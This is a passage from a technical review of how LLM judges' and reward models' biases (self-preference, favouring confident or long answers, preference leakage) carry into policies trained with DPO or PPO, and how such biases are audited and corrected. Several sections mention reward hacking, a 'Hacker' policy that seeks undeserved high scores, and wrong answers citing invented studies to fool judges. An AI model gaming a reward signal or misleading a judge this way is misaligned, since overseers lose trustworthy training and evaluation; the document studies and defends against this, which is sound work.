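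The two parts affect training differently. A judge that votes for wrong answers regardless of who wrote them makes the labels less accurate but doesn't tilt them towards its own style. Only the remaining tenth clearly reflects a preference for that style. The true share could be somewhat larger, because a replacement from a related model would share some of the judge's style, and the subtraction would also remove the preference for what they share.

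Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Each judge answered 100 questions, two outside models scored the answers, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

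The baseline can't remove general preferences for style, which is its purpose, because either answer in an outside pair can count as the given one. This makes the baseline half the rate of consistent verdicts. The scores may therefore include a judge's general preference for features that also appear in its own writing. The negative scores imply that some judges' labels push a policy away from the judge's own style. In Ansari and colleagues' medical comparison, all eight judges favoured their own answers, so the direction of the bias may also depend on the task and the measure.

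### What a reward model adds

In an explicit reward model, the preference for the judge's style becomes part of a score that developers can apply to any policy. If a policy occasionally writes like the judge, reinforcement learning can make such answers more common, even if the policy was not trained on the judge's text.

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were sensitive to the styles of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more probable the text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual styles. The test doesn't hold quality fixed, so a fair reward model could also show a correlation if one model's typical phrasing is more common in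 good answers. Fein and colleagues class this sensitivity among the biases that a simple linear correction doesn't remove.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested how reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open model family, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another data set did. Tulu had been trained on the same preference data with DPO, so Tulu and the reward models may have learned the same style from the labels. But the data also contained answers by an earlier version of Tulu, and the test doesn't show whether a judge's self-preference shaped the labels.

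The reward model's base model is a second source of bias. In the same test, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did, whichever data set they had learned from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on single words. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when both kinds learned from the same preference data, and it matched the base models' word probabilities. A reward model can therefore favour one family's writing even when it learns from a fair judge's labels.

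DPO doesn't have this second source, because its implicit reward is zero for every answer at the start. The policy still inherits its base model's habits through π_ref, but an explicit reward model from the same base can reward those habits again. Starting the reward model from a different base may reduce this double effect, but it can also lower the policy's performance. In the PPO tests of *RewardBench 2*, Tulu policies scored 59.5 to 60.7 on downstream tasks when trained with good reward models from their own lineage. They scored 54.5 to 56.4 with reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct, although those reward models did better on the benchmark itself.

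### What matters for DPO

To see how a preference for familiar text changes a policy, suppose the judge's bonus is b · log π_J(y|x), where π_J is the probability that the judge itself would write the answer. The ideal policy is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · π_J(y|x)^(b/β) · exp( r*(x, y)/β ).

The bias pulls the policy towards the judge's own distribution, more strongly when b is large or β is small. In real judges, the bias seems to depend on the average probability per token, since a bonus based on total probability would penalise every long answer. For answers of equal length, the two bonuses differ only in scale.

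A judge's preference for its own style has little effect on the trained model if the reference model almost never writes in that style, or almost always does. Suppose a judge picks the answer in its own style 57 per cent of the time when quality is equal, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.3. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that style by 20. If the style starts at 50 per cent of answers, its share rises to 95 per cent. A starting share of 1 per cent rises to 17 per cent, but one of 0.01 per cent rises only to 0.2 per cent. If 99 per cent of answers already have the style, the share rises by less than one percentage point.

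These figures hold for both methods in the ideal case. In practice, DPO's results also depend on who wrote the answers in each pair. If the pairs include the judge's own answers, DPO directly raises the probability of that text relative to the rejected answers, although its reliance on particular tokens may lead the policy to copy stock phrases instead of the general style. If the policy wrote both answers and seldom resembles the judge, few pairs contain an answer that the bias would favour, much as offline DPO had little to learn from when bold text was rare. If the policy learned to write by imitating the judge, both answers usually share the judge's style, so the style rarely affects which one the judge prefers.

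### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, the students, each to reproduce one teacher's answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

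If W_own is a student's win rate according to its own teacher and W_other its win rate according to its opponent's teacher, the leakage for that student is

( W_own − W_other ) / ( W_own + W_other ),

and the reported score averages this over the two students. A score of 24 per cent would result if each student won 62 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other. The score was 23.6 per cent for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 27.9 per cent for the Qwen students. It was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama.

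The table shows how the Mistral result for GPT-4o and Gemini changed with the student's connection to its judge.

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model that had imitated the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative in the judge's family | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| The judge's verdicts, through DPO | 5.2% |
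| Four sample answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The low score for DPO doesn't show that its loss limits self-preference. Fine-tuning trained the student to copy the judge's text, whereas in the DPO run the student first learned from human-written data and the judge then chose between two sampled answers to each prompt. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote those answers. If it wasn't the judge, the DPO student never trained on the judge's text. A fairer comparison would fine-tune one student on the chosen answers and train another with DPO on the pairs those answers came from.

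The score also combines bias in training with bias in evaluation. It is positive only if a student picks up habits in training and the related judge then rewards them. In the DPO run, the judge need not have those habits itself. A student could learn GPT-4o's preference for a certain length or format from its verdicts, and so win more often when GPT-4o is the judge.

The students acquired recognisable styles. A small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so a reward model could probably detect such differences too. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than by guessing, which counts against deliberate favouritism. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Neutralising the format lowered it to 9.8 per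 cent, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2 per cent.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same self-preferring labels. The closest is the keyword test by Hahm and colleagues, in which the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward favoured the biased text about equally often. In that test, the labels favoured the keyword because the answers containing it were better, not because the judge favoured the keyword itself.

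A direct test would need a judge whose self-preference has been measured well. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) offers a suitable measure: how much more the judge favours a related model than human labels do, minus the same figure for six control judges. The judge would compare its own answers with equally good answers by another model, and human annotators would label the same pairs as a control. Researchers would then train a DPO policy and a reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same base model each time, and use PPO to optimise a second policy against each reward model.

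The policies should share a fixed reference model and have equal KL divergence from it. The outcome measure should be how much more probability the judge assigns to each policy's answers than a panel of other models does, since using the judge's own verdicts would reintroduce its bias. Repeating the experiment without the judge's text in the pairs, and with a reference model that already imitates the judge, would test the two conditions that DPO is likely to depend on most.

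### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers, judges them and trains on its own judgements. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the method with iterative DPO and reported that the model became better at both following instructions and judging. Although the model compares only its own answers, it can still favour those more typical of its writing, and training then makes such answers more likely.

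*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, log π_t(y|x). In the ideal case, one round of training gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose the model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. At β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the first answer's share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent. If the starting model remained the judge, the share would reach only 84 per cent after three rounds. The loop accelerates because training changes both the policy and which answers are familiar to the judge, even if the weight on familiarity never grows. The loop helps when the likelier answer is better, but entrenches a mistake when it is worse. The effect should be weaker for a model that gives written verdicts, because it should depend less on its own probabilities.

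Other biases can grow in the same loop. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the answers selected by a policy's implicit reward averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, until a length correction evened out the difference. *CREAM* (2024) describes how overconfident labels accumulate over the rounds, especially in small models, and gives more weight to labels that stay consistent across successive versions of the model. Comparing versions can expose unstable labels, but it would miss a bias that every version shares.

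Unreliable rewards do more damage when the same parameters are used for both answering and judging, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026). If the reward model is separate and frozen, updates to the policy can't alter it, but it also can't improve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called meta-rewarding, which trains the judge along with the policy because a judge that doesn't improve leads to reward hacking, where the policy exploits the judge's flaws.

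### Panels of judges from different families

Combining verdicts from several model families reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own answers. Suppose a judge picks its own answer over an equally good one by an outside model 71 per cent of the time, and two other judges are indifferent. If the three decide independently, a majority vote picks the first judge's answer 61 per cent of the time. Excluding any judge from comparisons that involve its own answers would remove the remaining effect. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a finer adjustment, which gives a judge less weight on answers that are familiar to it, but this requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

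*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a majority vote over judges from several families. The judges' self-preferences were small, and the Qwen judge favoured its own family's output 2.78 per cent less than the other judges did. The vote was therefore a precaution, and the result doesn't show how well a panel corrects a strong bias.

A panel of judges cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's story experiment, the trained OLMo-2 and Zephyr models largely agreed on which stories training had made more familiar, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80 across the two sets of stories. A panel of both might therefore still favour the general style of chatbots over other good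 writing.

Changing how judges compare answers can also reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare answers on five separate qualities and take the majority verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. Li and colleagues tested corrections on human-labelled comparisons that included answers by models trained on GPT-4's output. Paraphrasing the answers and changing the judge's instructions did not reduce the bias, but calibrating the verdicts on a separate set of examples cut it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

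## Preference for confident answers

A reward model and a model trained with DPO can both learn a judge's preference for confident wording, but the value of such wording depends on whether the answer is right. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" is less useful than "Canberra" if Canberra is correct, and more useful if it isn't. A fair judge would mark down the hedge when the answer is right and reward it when the answer is wrong, while a biased judge marks it down either way.

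### How judges react to hedges

In the tests by Yin and colleagues, fake authority misled the three judges more often than assertive wording did. When the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71 per cent and Gemma 4 only 51 per cent. A warning in the judge's prompt raised these figures to 91, 83 and 75 per cent. The warning contained no facts about the questions, so the fake citations probably caused at least the mistakes it prevented. For assertive wording, a similar warning raised the two weaker judges' accuracy from 92 and 93 per cent to 96 per cent and made no difference to Claude's.

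The form of the judging prompt also affects how strongly judges favour confident answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it. With a baseline prompt, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. One alternative prompt reduced it to 2 points or less, while another raised it to between 8 and 14.

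*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an older study, gives the most detail because it changed the wording of right and wrong answers separately. It took pairs with one correct answer and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to either answer. The table shows how often each of three of its judges picked the correct answer.

| Added wording | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
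|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Hedge on the wrong answer | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hedge on the correct answer | 46.8% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Claim of certainty on the wrong answer | 84.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Claim of certainty on the correct answer | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.9% |

These judges preferred plain statements to both hedged answers and claims of certainty, whether the answers were right or wrong. Hedging reduced their preference more than claiming certainty did. If we treat all the pairs as equally difficult, a hedge lowers an answer's log-odds of being preferred by about 0.6 with GPT-4o as the judge and by 1.3 to 1.6 with Llama 3 8B. In the ideal case with β = 0.1, even the smaller reduction multiplies the trained model's odds of giving a plain answer rather than an equally good hedged one by about 400.

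A judge that can't check an answer might reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error, which could explain some of the penalty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and their unhedged answers 40 per cent of the time. But the 2024 study also tested a judge that had a reference answer and so didn't need this clue. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 73.7 per cent of the same answers with hedges. Human judges on this task were about equally accurate with and without hedges (87.0 and 87.3 per cent).

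The penalty for hedging can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, but in only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Suppose a fair judge gives an assertive answer 1 point more than a hedged one when the answer is correct and 1 point less when it is wrong. A policy that is correct with probability p gains 2p − 1 points on average by being assertive, so it should hedge when p is below 50 per cent. If a bias against hedging adds 0.6 points to every assertive answer, the average gain becomes 2p − 0.4, and hedging scores higher only when p is below 20 per cent.

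### Confidence is not agreement

Confidence is distinct from sycophancy, which is agreement with the user. "No, that is certainly wrong" is confident but disagrees, and "you may well be right" agrees but hedges. The covariance theorem that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy also covers confidence.

Zhou and colleagues tested assertive and sycophantic wording separately and found that a judge can be more susceptible to one than the other. Assertive wording overturned 44 per cent of the correct verdicts of Selene-1-Mini, a small model trained for judging, while sycophantic wording overturned 30 per cent. For the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6 and 14 per cent.

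The two biases also respond differently to correction. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models the same answers in a direct form and with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred the direct form of wrong answers. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. They then found and removed the direction in each model's hidden representation that separates hedged from direct answers, which greatly reduced the bias. The corrected models tended to favour direct wording on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged wording where they couldn't. Sycophancy was harder to correct this way, so it probably has a more complicated representation.

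Older reward models also score plain statements higher than both hedges and claims of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with certainty markers 0.82. In human preference data, certainty markers were slightly more common in the rejected answers, and raters were biased against hedges. Models trained with RLHF nevertheless used more certainty markers than hedges, whereas base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges. A penalty mainly on hedges could produce this change without any reward for sounding certain.

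### High and low scores on the same answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an explicit reward model, ArmoRM (built on Llama 3 8B), and the implicit reward of a DPO model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, for the same bias. They took pairs from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. Both models showed the same pattern in four conditions.

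| Comparison | Result for both models |
|---|---|
| Original chosen and rejected answers, no scores | Mostly prefer the chosen answer |
| Chosen answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high confidence | Prefer the rejected answer much more often than before |
| The same chosen answer with high and low confidence | Consistently favour high confidence |
| The same rejected answer with high and low confidence | Consistently favour high confidence |

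The last two comparisons are matched-pair tests, since only the score differs. The last is the clearest evidence of bias, because high confidence in a poor answer has no merit. When Leng and colleagues removed the prompt and kept only the appended scores, the preference weakened but remained.

For the DPO model, the matched-pair test also measures behaviour directly. The two versions share every token before the score, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the implicit reward. If h and l stand for the high and low scores, what remains is

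r̂(x, y, h) − r̂(x, y, l) = β [ log( π(h|x, y) / π_ref(h|x, y) ) − log( π(l|x, y) / π_ref(l|x, y) ) ].

A positive difference means that training shifted the policy towards writing the high score after this answer. For ArmoRM, a positive difference is only an incentive, which affects behaviour once a policy optimises the reward.

Preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so ArmoRM and the DPO model probably generalised their preference for confident answers from something else, such as assertive prose. The DPO model must have acquired this preference during preference training, because its implicit reward is zero for every answer when that training starts. ArmoRM could also have inherited some of its preference from its base model.

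Leng and colleagues also asked policies to rate their confidence in their own answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Both models' scores were widely spread before this training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. The same change appeared on five other data sets.

These tests show the bias under both methods but can't show which one produces more of it, because ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B had different base models and learned from different labels, as did the two policies.

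### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

One correction retrains the reward model and then runs PPO as usual. Leng and colleagues call it PPO-M. They make four versions of each preference pair, with high and low confidence on both the chosen and the rejected answer, and minimise

L_PPO-M = −E[ log σ( r(x̂, y⁺, h) − r(x̂, y⁺, l) ) + log σ( r(x̂, y⁻, l) − r(x̂, y⁻, h) ) ],

where x̂ is the prompt with the request for a confidence score. The first term favours high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second favours low confidence on the rejected one. A flat bonus for high scores lowers one term's loss but raises the other's by at least as much. The reward model can therefore reduce the loss only by connecting confidence with quality. The loss never compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so Leng and colleagues use it to fine-tune a finished reward model instead of training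 one from scratch.

PPO-M still relies on the original labels to decide which answers deserve confidence. If an LLM judge chose a wrong answer because it sounded assertive, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer. A rejected answer may also be correct but less well explained than its rival. Where the data set provides quality scores, Leng and colleagues reduce this second problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in score.

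Their other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the policy's answer, scores the remaining text, and computes

r = r₀ + w( r₀ − m )( s − 0.5 ).

Here r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose m = 1. An answer with r₀ = 2 earns 2.8 points if the policy states 90 per cent confidence and 1.4 if it states 20 per cent. An answer with r₀ = 0 earns −0.8 points at 90 per cent confidence and 0.6 at 20 per cent.

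The formula has two weaknesses. First, the adjustment is linear in s, so it never favours an intermediate value. When an answer's expected score is above m, stating 100 per cent gives the highest expected reward, even if the answer has a substantial chance of being wrong. Second, the running average combines scores from different prompts, which are not directly comparable because Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. A mediocre answer to a prompt with generally high scores can therefore count as good. Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt, as GRPO does, would avoid this second problem.

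The DPO version, CDPO, adds the PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss and replaces each explicit reward with an implicit one:

L_CDPO = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) + w( log σ( r̂(x̂, y⁺, h) − r̂(x̂, y⁺, l) ) + log σ( r̂(x̂, y⁻, l) − r̂(x̂, y⁻, h) ) ) ].

In this loss, w is a separate weight, set to 0.5 for Mistral 7B and 1 for Llama 3 8B. The answer's tokens cancel again in the added terms, so these terms train the policy only on which score to write after a given answer.

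PPO-C has no counterpart in offline DPO, because its formula uses an answer newly written by the current policy, the confidence stated in that answer, and an average of recent rewards. Offline DPO trains on fixed answers, usually without stated confidence, and has no separate reward model to score them. Developers could use the adjusted reward in iterative DPO by sampling answers with stated confidence, scoring them with the formula and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, though Leng and colleagues did not test this.

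### What the corrections achieved

Leng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that always states 90 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time has an error of 30 points. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B, averaged over six data sets, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. All the runs derive from the same fine-tuned model.

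| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.6 points | 55.2% |
| PPO | 40.1 points | 55.7% |
| PPO-M | 32.7 points | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 35.3 points | 55.1% |
| DPO | 39.5 points | 55.7% |
| DPO, then ordinary DPO on the calibration pairs | 32.5 points | 56.4% |
| DPO, then CDPO on the calibration pairs | 26.4 points | 56.4% |

All three corrections reduced the error with little change in accuracy. CDPO had the lowest error, but the comparison doesn't show that the correction works better with DPO than with PPO. The DPO and PPO runs used different preference data, and CDPO trained the policy directly on pairs with confidence scores. On Mistral, ordinary DPO on those pairs, without the confidence scores, produced more than half of CDPO's improvement, so that share came from the further training. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO on the extra pairs lowered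 the error only from 49.8 to 48.8 points, while CDPO lowered it to 32.9.

The ranking of the PPO corrections depends on the model. With Llama 3 8B, the error averaged 41.1 points after PPO, 37.5 after PPO-M and 33.4 after PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at about 54 per cent. Raising w in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2 produced most of its reduction in error but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

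These averages hardly support Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Calibration error rose by half a point on Mistral and fell by about 1.5 points on Llama. Stated confidence can rise without increasing calibration error if accuracy rises too, as it did here.

Another PPO run gives better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. It included the requests for confidence scores but used the uncorrected reward model, so PPO could act directly on the preference for high scores. Llama's average error rose to 45.9 points, and its stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it averaged 0.51, down from 0.55 before preference training.

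The corrected models were still badly overconfident on hard questions. Llama trained with PPO-M got 12 per cent of answers right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it answered without written reasoning. Its calibration error was 84 points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 96 per cent.

### Overconfidence without a preference for confidence

Calibration studies often measure token probabilities instead of stated confidence. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 90 per cent in a multiple-choice question, the researchers count that as its confidence in B. Preference training can distort these probabilities even if the judge doesn't favour confident-sounding answers.

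With a small β, preference training turns a judge's mild preference for one answer into near-certainty. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a related argument about DPO. Supervised fine-tuning fits the probability of an output, so it can learn that an answer is right 70 per cent of the time. DPO fits the probability that one output is preferred to another, and raising that probability pushes the policy towards near-certainty about the preferred output.

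Xiao and colleagues corrected the problem by fine-tuning models on questions with known answers after preference training. This reduced the calibration error from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent across several models and methods. Some versions also group questions by the model's confidence and train the confidence in each group towards the model's accuracy on that group. Unlike PPO-M and CDPO, the method uses correct answers instead of preferences, so a judge's bias towards confident wording can't affect it. But it requires known answers, which open-ended tasks rarely have.

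They also prove that a model can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy. Beyond it, developers must accept some calibration error to get more correct answers. Low calibration error alone is a poor goal, because a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent is perfectly calibrated when the correct options are evenly spread, even though its answers are no better than guesses.

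### From numbers to prose

A bias towards high confidence scores is only indirect evidence of a bias towards confident prose. The two probably have something in common, because reward models and judges penalise both low scores and hedges. But they differ when the confidence expressed is high. The models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high scores, whereas the older judges and the reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* rated plain statements above explicit claims of certainty.

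*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people may hedge to be polite or strengthen a claim to persuade, as well as to express how certain they are. A judge that marks down "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" could therefore be penalising politeness rather than doubt.

Correcting a model's stated confidence scores does not necessarily change how confident its prose sounds. The extra terms in CDPO act only on the score that follows the answer, so a policy could learn to write "Confidence: 3" below a paragraph that contains no hedge. Leng and colleagues did not count hedges before and after their corrections, so the effect on prose is unknown.

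Models' unprompted hedges are still a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. The wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out what it referred to, models answered wrongly 52 per cent of the time, but they hedged those wrong answers about as often as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions. Only 6 per cent of their answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context.

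## Detecting inherited biases and checking corrections

Developers can look for an inherited bias in the labels, the reward and the trained model's answers. They can check the labels and answers under both methods, but they can check the reward before training a policy only if they use an explicit reward model, because DPO's implicit reward forms as the policy trains.

### Auditing the labels

A simple audit measures how well length alone predicts the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this for eight benchmarks with a classifier given only length. It predicted the human labels 49 per cent of the time on Anthropic's dialogues, no better than guessing, and 96 per cent of the time on RewardBench 2. A high figure doesn't prove a bias, since length may correlate with quality. Comparing the figures for the judge's labels and trusted human labels on the same pairs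 is more informative. If length predicts 65 per cent of the judge's choices but only 55 per cent of the human ones, the judge probably gives length too much weight. The same comparison works for bold text, hedges and, if the script saved it, the order of the answers.

Tests for specific biases find only those that someone has thought to measure. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A large "teacher" model rewrites the rejected answers in a data set to appeal to a known bias, and a judge compares them with the chosen answers. When the judge makes a mistake, the teacher uses the judge's explanation to propose a bias that could explain the mistake. The teacher then rewrites the rejected answers in a second data set to appeal to the proposed bias, and the method keeps the proposal if the judge's error rate rises.

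The search produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven open models, including a preference for novel information and one for answers that exactly match a source text. The rewrites raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. That figure probably overstates the effect, because Lai and colleagues kept only biases that raised errors on those same questions, however slightly. Developers should therefore test the proposed biases again on new pairs.

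### Looking inside the judge

If a judge's weights are public, developers can also look for the source of a bias inside it. Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the internal activations of 41 open judges during a comparison and checked whether the verdict changed. Part of the position bias depends on a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for heads picked at random. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51 per cent on others.

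Length bias corresponds to a direction in the judge's hidden representation. Removing that direction moved the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judges agreed with human labels no more often than before, which suggests that reducing length bias does not necessarily make a judge better at recognising quality.

To get better labels, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts human labels from a judge's activations. They tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is the worse one. Even after averaging over both answer orders, fifty judges had a mean agreement of 46 per cent with the human labels. The probe agreed 85 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

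They also used a probe to label training pairs for DPO. A small policy trained on the judge's own verdicts agreed with held-out human labels 46 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for one trained on the probe's labels and 83 per cent for one trained on human labels. Part of this gain may come from the opposite length bias, a preference for shorter answers, because always picking the shorter answer is right 80 per cent of the time on LLMBar. On RewardBench 2 the gain was only 1 to 3 points.

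### Matched pairs before and after training

Developers can run matched-pair tests on an explicit reward model before they train a policy, when a bias is still easy to fix. They can retrain the reward model, subtract a penalty from its scores, or remove the direction that encodes the bias from its hidden representation, then repeat the test. They can use the corrected reward model to train any number of policies.

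Developers can run the same test on DPO's implicit reward, as Hahm and colleagues showed with a planted keyword, but only after training has begun. By the time the test reveals a bias, the policy has it, and removing it usually means changing the data or the loss and training again. A pilot run on a fraction of the pairs can reveal the bias earlier. Developers could also correct the implicit reward and optimise a new policy against it, but this would bring back the second stage that DPO avoids.

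The later test does have the advantage of directly measuring a change in the policy, as it did for stated confidence. Dividing the difference in implicit reward by β gives the shift in the policy's log-odds of writing one version rather than the other. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 means the odds have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

An explicit reward model also lets developers search for answers that score higher than they deserve. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a policy called the Hacker to find such answers and a network called the Auditor to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. Good answers also score highly, so the score alone can't identify the undeserving ones. The method treats an answer as suspicious if it outscores the chosen answer in the data but differs from it in a direction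 unlike the one that separates chosen from rejected answers.

This search can find weaknesses that nobody had listed, but it treats the labels as correct. If a judge chose padded answers throughout the data, padding would be part of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the Auditor would probably accept it.

### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth and colleagues object that a correction can pass audits like these and still fail. Suppose a penalty removes a reward model's bias towards length. The policy then gains less reward from long answers, but as much as before from every other feature the reward model overrates. If shorter answers contain fewer hedges and the reward model gives hedges lower scores, the policy may become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The correction would still pass a length audit on a fixed set of answers,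 because the new problem appears only in the answers the policy writes after training.

A theorem shows that no score on a fixed test distribution can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias or overcorrected. This holds for any score that depends on the test answers' features, their rewards before and after the correction, and even their true quality, which real benchmarks don't contain.

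In an example adapted from their proof, answers have three normally distributed features (length, confidence and accuracy), each measured in standard deviations. Only accuracy should count, but the reward model gives one point per standard deviation of each feature. The correction removes the points for length. The features are unrelated in the test answers, so the audit shows that the reward no longer depends on length and otherwise works as before.

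Suppose that developers train four different starting models on this corrected reward, with β = 1. Training on it instead of the original reward changes the average of each of the other features by minus that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's own answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
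|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit result are the same in every row. Only the starting model differs, so a test that doesn't include that model's answers can't predict which row applies.

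Lamparth and colleagues define substitution broadly, as any change in another irrelevant feature, including a decrease. They would apply the term to a correction that made a policy less overconfident but also less accurate, even though no new bias had replaced the old one.

Tests that only rank answers also cannot detect a change in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the rankings stay the same, but the policy is affected as if β had doubled. A change in the policy may then come from weaker optimisation rather than from a change in the bias.

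The theorem proves that a fixed test can mislead, but it does not establish how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. A fixed test is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models, but too imprecise to confirm that a correction worked.

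### What measuring the trained policies adds

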